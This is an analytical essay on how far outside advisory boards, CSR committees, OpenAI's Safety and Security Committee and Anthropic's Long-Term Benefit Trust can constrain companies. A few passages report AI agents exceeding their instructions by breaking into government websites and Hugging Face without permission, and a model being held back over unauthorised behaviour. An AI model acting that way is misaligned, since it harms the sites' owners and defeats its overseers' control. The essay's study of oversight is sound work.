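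Chu and colleagues paired as many as 1,376 firms that formed committees with similar firms in the same country and industry that never did, and their results held. But they chose the pairs by features such as size, ownership and board structure, not by recent injuries or emissions. If some firms formed committees after an unusually bad year for accidents, their injury rates would probably have fallen anyway. This objection applies less to the emissions result, because a temporary spike in emissions would normally have faded well before the third year.

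India and South Africa made CSR committees compulsory. If committees reduce emissions and injuries by themselves, they should do so there too, but Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement. They suggest that firms use a committee better when they have weighed the pros and cons and chosen to have one. But the result would look the same if committees did nothing and the firms that volunteered for them were already planning to improve. Other features of the two countries could also explain it.

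### Ratings and daily practice

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is more favourable to committees but uses weaker measures. *Board-level governance and corporate social responsibility* (Hussain, Khan and colleagues, 2023) combined 89 samples. In the eight that covered CSR committees and CSR performance, the average correlation was 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Whether a firm has a committee therefore statistically explains about 5% of the variation in performance. The correlation between having a committee and how much a firm discloses about CSR was 0.20, across seven samples.

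These simple correlations don't adjust for company size or industry. Board size correlated with better CSR performance (0.21) almost as strongly as having a committee did. Big companies tend to have large boards, specialist committees and staff who can fill in questionnaires, so company size may explain part of both results. Many of the original studies also measured performance with commercial ratings, on which companies can score well for policies and reporting as well as for lower pollution. A newer meta-analysis, *Do Board Characteristics Influence Carbon Disclosure?* (2026), covers what companies report about their emissions, not how much they emit.

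The results of the eight samples on performance also varied widely. Hussain and colleagues attributed about 90% of that variation to real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what to expect from any one committee.

Some researchers have therefore begun to study what committees do. *Do CSR Committees Pay Off?* (Lopes, 2026) analysed 1,621 listed firms in 36 countries from 2010 to 2021. Firms with committees were more likely to have formal routines for planning CSR work, dealing with the people affected by it and reporting the results. Firms with these routines tended to have better financial results and higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. After controlling for the routines, Lopes found that having a committee was still associated with higher ESG ratings, but with lower financial performance. She concluded that committees benefit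 firms mainly through the practices they help to establish. That is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if a determined chief executive had created both the committee and the routines.

*CSR Governance Committee and Carbon Emission Performance* (2025) tests whether a committee's effect on emissions depends on its size, its independence, its chair's independence and how often it meets. The sample is large and medium-sized non-financial firms from 2010 to 2020. The paper concludes that CSR committees play a vital role in helping firms reduce emissions. The same approach would suit AI companies' advisory boards, which differ from one another at least as much as CSR committees do.

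*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023) found that firms that began linking executives' pay to ESG measures improved on key ESG outcomes, though not financially. This is compatible with the more sceptical result of Berrone and Gomez-Mejia's 2009 study, which also examined pay. A committee may achieve little if it leaves pay alone, but getting executives' bonuses tied to emissions gives them a reason to cut emissions.

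### What prestige does for investors

The evidence that prestige impresses investors is stronger than the evidence that it changes a company's decisions. *Interorganizational Endorsements And The Performance Of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (Stuart, Hoang and Hybels, 1999) found that young biotechnology firms with prominent business partners and corporate investors went public sooner and at higher valuations than comparable firms without them. Much of the benefit came from the partners' status. Chicago Booth's *Building a Name* explains that investors find it hard to judge a new company by its short record and early-stage science, so they look for signs they can understand.

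The partners in that study were organisations that had invested in the firms or formed alliances with them. An adviser who attends a few meetings a year risks much less, so investors should learn less about the company from the adviser's name.

Chok's *Raising Capital with Uncertainty* studied science-based firms whose scientific advisory board members had indirect ties to the US drug regulator's expert committees. Prestigious underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares, competed for these firms' business. Underwriters usually prefer to price new shares low, but this competition led them to price the shares too high. The advisers' connections therefore helped the firms raise money, partly at the buyers' expense.

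Prestige can also be a reliable sign of quality. Colombo, Meoli and Vismara examined 254 European biotechnology firms that went public between 1990 and 2009. Firms with ties to prestigious universities had higher valuations and performed better afterwards, so investors had good reason to pay more. The ties mattered most for firms whose own leaders had weak scientific reputations. If the same holds for AI, a leading company has little to gain from famous advisers who vouch for its technical skill, which few people doubt, and more to gain from advisers who make it look careful or fair.

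Investors may value directors' committees too. Orazalin and colleagues found that firms with a sustainability committee had a ratio of market value to book value of assets about 3% higher than other firms, even though their emissions were also higher. This comparison has the same selection problem as their result on emissions, but it still shows why a rise in a company's value after it appoints a board is poor evidence that the board has influence. None of the biotechnology studies measured whether firms followed their advisers' advice.

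### How far directors can stand in for advisers

Directors' committees are an imperfect proxy for outside advisory boards. Chu and colleagues deliberately excluded advisory groups that were not part of a firm's board, so their 8.8% figure does not directly measure the effect of such groups. But if committees with directors' powers reduce emissions by less than a tenth, it would be surprising if advisers without those powers typically achieved more.

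Still, the figure is not a strict upper limit. The typical CSR committee in the study had four or five members. They were more likely than other directors to be company insiders and had no more expertise in CSR. An advisory board of leading specialists could tell a company things that none of its directors knew. Expert advisers might outperform directors on a technical question, such as whether a safety test is sound, but do worse at deciding whether to give up a profitable product.

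The study is more useful as a guide to how often such bodies close. About 17% of the CSR committees closed during the period, and firms later revived about a tenth of those. Firms often reported closing a committee after dealing with the concerns that had prompted it, and passing any remaining duties to the full board or another committee. Firms have an obvious reason to describe closures this way, but some of these committees had probably finished their work.

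### What would a real test need?

A study of AI companies would need to record when each company appointed its advisers, what powers and information they had, and how often they met. It would also need a comparable measure of conduct across companies, such as serious incidents per million users, for several years before and after the appointment. Harm from AI has no standard unit, as carbon emissions do, and a company that looks harder for incidents will report more of them. The study would also need a comparison group of companies that faced similar pressure but appointed no advisers. The AI Company Data Initiative intends to repeat its survey and could collect much of this data if it added questions about outside advisers and incidents.

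The small number of companies is a harder problem. Suppose that advisory boards reduce incidents by 10% on average, and that the yearly change in incidents varies between companies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A study would need about 140 companies with boards and 140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Researchers could find that many businesses that use AI, but far fewer companies develop the most advanced models.

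For those developers, it would be better to compare decisions within a single company. Before each moderately risky product launch, managers would write down what they planned to do. The company would then send a random half of these plans to its advisers and record what it did in every case. Suppose it changed 20 of the 50 plans that the advisers reviewed and seven of the 50 that they did not. The best estimate would be that the advisers changed about 13 decisions, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The trial would still miss any plan that staff had dropped earlier because they expected the advisers to object, so the company would have to start its records when a project begins.

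## Outsiders with formal power at AI companies

A few outsiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have rights that no advisory board has. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors. If advisory boards are weak mainly because companies can ignore them, these two bodies should have much more influence. There is no clear public case yet of either body using its power against management, so this remains unconfirmed.

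### How to design a board

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list the choices that companies developing the most advanced AI face when they set up a body to promote ethical behaviour. They judge each option by how much it might reduce serious harm to society.

| Choice | Main options | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review risk management, interpret the company's principles, hear whistleblowers | Overseeing releases takes expertise and time that part-time members may lack |
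| Legal structure | A separate entity with a contract, or a part of the company | A separate entity is more independent but learns less about the company |
| Membership | The company or a special committee picks the first members; the board or the company picks later ones | A company that picks every member can change the board's direction over time |
| Decisions | Binding or advisory, by simple or larger majorities | A high voting threshold can bias the board towards inaction |
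| Resources | Money from the company, a trust or philanthropists; information from managers, staff or outside auditors | The company can use its money as leverage and give one-sided information |

A company can make an outside board's decisions binding by signing a contract. Even then, the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breaking the contract. Schuett and colleagues suggested that the contract could let the company's directors override the board by the same voting majority. For example, if three-quarters of the board voted to stop a release, three-quarters of the directors would have to vote to allow it. They expected binding boards to be more effective, but doubted that many companies would accept one. The only example they knew of was Meta's Oversight Board.

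They were ambivalent about prestige. Directors may take senior people more seriously, which matters most on a board that can only advise. But they noted that celebrities add "glamor", which the company can use for publicity, and that junior people often do the actual work.

Schuett and colleagues based their board designs partly on the failures at Google and Axon. They concluded from Google's council that badly chosen first members can threaten a board's survival, and they would allow a company to remove members only for special reasons, never for the substance of their decisions. This advice is sensible, but they argued for their designs without testing them. They also warned that a board could do harm if other teams relied on its reviews and checked their own work less carefully.

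### How a veto changes the calculation

In the earlier example of a risky product, the company stood to gain 50 and expected to lose only 30 from any harm, so only the threat of public dissent could stop the launch. A committee with a veto that counted the whole harm to society would expect a loss of 120 and block the product. It could do so in secret, so confidentiality weakens it much less than it weakens an adviser.

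The committee still needs accurate information. If managers persuade it that the chance of harm is 0.05 instead of 0.2, it expects a loss of only 30 and approves the launch.

The company can also weaken the veto by replacing the committee's members or rewriting its mandate. Each time the committee blocks a product like this one, the company forgoes 20, which is its gain of 50 minus its own expected loss of 30. If it expects ten such vetoes, it would gain 200 by avoiding them, so the veto is secure only if replacing the members or rewriting the mandate would cost the company more than 200.

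### Two boards that used their power

Two Harvard legal scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, argue that people with the power to override investors can damage the cause they want to protect. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their paper and an interview with Fried. One of their cases is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission.

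In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and seven US states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. It later spun off its ice cream businesses.

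The other case is OpenAI. The directors of its nonprofit legally controlled the company when they fired Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors reinstated him. Those most concerned about safety lost their board seats. As at Google in 2019, employees had more power than the people meant to oversee the company.

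Fried thinks both groups achieved the opposite of what they wanted. This is easy to see at Ben & Jerry's, where the licensee gained permanent rights, but harder to establish at OpenAI, because nobody knows how the company would have treated safety if the directors had kept Altman. Both cases still fit the calculation above, because the directors' decisions were so costly to investors or employees that those groups attacked the directors' authority instead of arguing about the decisions.

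### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory group of directors. OpenAI (2024) gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first members. He left in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee also gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches until OpenAI had addressed its concerns, according to Fortune (2024).

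It is less clear whether the committee could stop a launch if the other directors disagreed. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". A year later, Kolter said the committee could "request delays", but also that it could delay or block a release.

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI needed permission from California and Delaware to restructure. Fortune (2025) reported that the two states made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with the company. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, adds that California's agreement names only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Fried expects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the terms if the structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price. OpenAI would still have to ask them, whereas Google could close its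 council with a note on a blog post.

Fried doubts that the committee's members are independent enough. He says that Altman selected the current board and that nearly every director of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation is also a director of the business. Sitting on both boards should help the committee's members learn what the company is planning, but it also means they may have to block a product they approved in their other role.

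The appointment of Paul Christiano in September 2026 partly addresses this criticism. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a nonprofit research group and worked on testing AI models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation made him a director and a member of the committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the business's board. He kept his government post, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

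In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A specialist with these views is unlikely to accept a reassuring briefing without question. But he is only one board member, and he asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify.

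### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after Christiano's statement, OpenAI said it was delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

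The committee exists to make decisions like this, but Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised and does not mention the committee. The committee may have ordered the delay, supported it or had no part in it. Staff may also have held the model back because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the veto influenced the decision without being used.

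OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. The incidents with its agents were already public, AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. The committee's part in the decision therefore counts as "no public trace". In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed or blocked a release, so even a complete list of OpenAI's delays would not show how many the committee caused.

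### A letter from three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, around the start of October 2026. A week later they published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because, they wrote, "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

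Two of the three people OpenAI dismissed had worked on the investigation into how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the dismissals to the investigation. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, the outside group auditing the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both accounts, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

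The letter indicates what some staff expect from these bodies. They thought that overseers of safety should care about how OpenAI treats its researchers, as well as which models it releases. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They did not ask the committee to stop a release or reverse the dismissals. It is unclear whether any of the three bodies acted on the letter.

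It is also unclear what the Mission Advisory Council is. No other public description of it has been found, and the letter does not give its powers, its start date or its members, who could be outsiders, staff or both. Its name suggests that it only gives advice, yet the researchers listed it among the oversight bodies. Unlike OpenAI's council on well-being, it can't be giving the company much prestige, since hardly anyone outside seems to know it exists.

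The dispute matters to the Safety and Security Committee because company leaders brief it on safety evaluations. Schuett and coauthors recommended that overseers also build relationships with a few trusted employees, who can tell them what management leaves out. Korbak and coauthors wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the committee may have lost some of its best sources just as it gained a member who could make good use of them.

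### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives outsiders power over who directs the company, not over individual products. The Trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's legal designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that it was set up to serve a purpose, whereas most trusts benefit particular people. The Trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, and later three. It would also receive advance notice of certain important actions, so the directors it elected could try to stop them.

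Anthropic argues that directors need both accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public interest, especially when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly those about AI's risks and effects on society, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). This advice is private, but managers have more reason to listen to trustees who can replace most of the board than to a council that can only resign.

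The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each director as of early October 2026. The board had grown to seven seats, and the Trust had the right to fill four of them, but one of those four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust therefore had a majority of the seats but not of the votes. The trustees could have changed this by filling the empty seat, but they may have seen no urgent conflict or struggled to find a suitable person.

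The trustees are as distinguished as the members of prestigious advisory boards. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, joined that October. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organisation, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank.

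None of the four became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That may suit its main task, since choosing directors requires judgement of people more than technical knowledge. It is a greater weakness when the trustees advise on a particular model's risks.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But trustees who know that such jobs are possible have a reason to stay on good terms with management, even if they own no shares. A long waiting period between leaving the Trust and joining the company would reduce this incentive.

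### The founders' share

Anthropic filed to list its shares on 26 October 2026. The table shows how it planned to divide the votes, based on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
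| F | A company that the seven founders own, with one share | 50.1% on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The other 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders keep their 50.1% even if they give away nearly all their other shares. They lose it once fewer than three of them have belonged to their joint company for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no end date.

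Critics object that this leaves public shareholders little say over the company's strategy. That could be good for safety, because shareholders who want faster growth can't vote out the directors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. The founders' votes make that easier, but they don't protect the company from a falling share price, which could make it harder to raise money or keep staff.

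The arrangement may protect the Trust less from the founders, whose decisions it most needs to check, than from outside investors. Before the filing, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors, according to Fried. He considered this a strength because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid extreme decisions. Mowshowitz reads the filing as now letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees side with them. In early October, loops complained that the agreement governing the Trust was still secret, which made claims about its independence hard to test.

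The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, including the former Netflix chief executive Reed Hastings. There is no known case of the trustees removing a director, or of the directors they chose outvoting management. These directors may have changed decisions in private or agreed with management.

### What power leaves unsolved

Kolter's committee has the formal power to stop a launch, and Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the company's board, so neither group has to resign to get attention. But the only outsiders at these companies known to have used formal power against management are the OpenAI directors who fired Altman. He returned as CEO within days, and most of them left the board.

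Even when outsiders have formal power, it matters who chooses them. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, which limits the company's control over later appointments but also lets the first trustees' outlook persist for years. At OpenAI, Fried's complaint that Altman chose the overseers would matter even if their veto were clear.

The information that the Safety and Security Committee receives is easier to improve. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. If those evaluators reported directly to the committee, its members could compare the evaluators' findings with management's briefings before deciding on a release.

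Pressure from investors and employees is the hardest problem, because it grows with the amount of money at stake. A veto over a company's best model could lower the value of everyone's shares. OpenAI's committee has some protection because the company can't end its agreements with California and Delaware on its own. Anthropic's trustees depend more on the goodwill of founders and employees, who would also bear much of the cost of a veto.

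Both bodies could make their influence easier to judge without revealing trade secrets. The committee could publish how many releases it reviewed, delayed and refused each year. The trustees could report how often managers rejected their advice on major decisions. One year without a refusal would prove little, but several such years in which outside evaluators kept finding serious problems would suggest that the committee's power is mainly formal.
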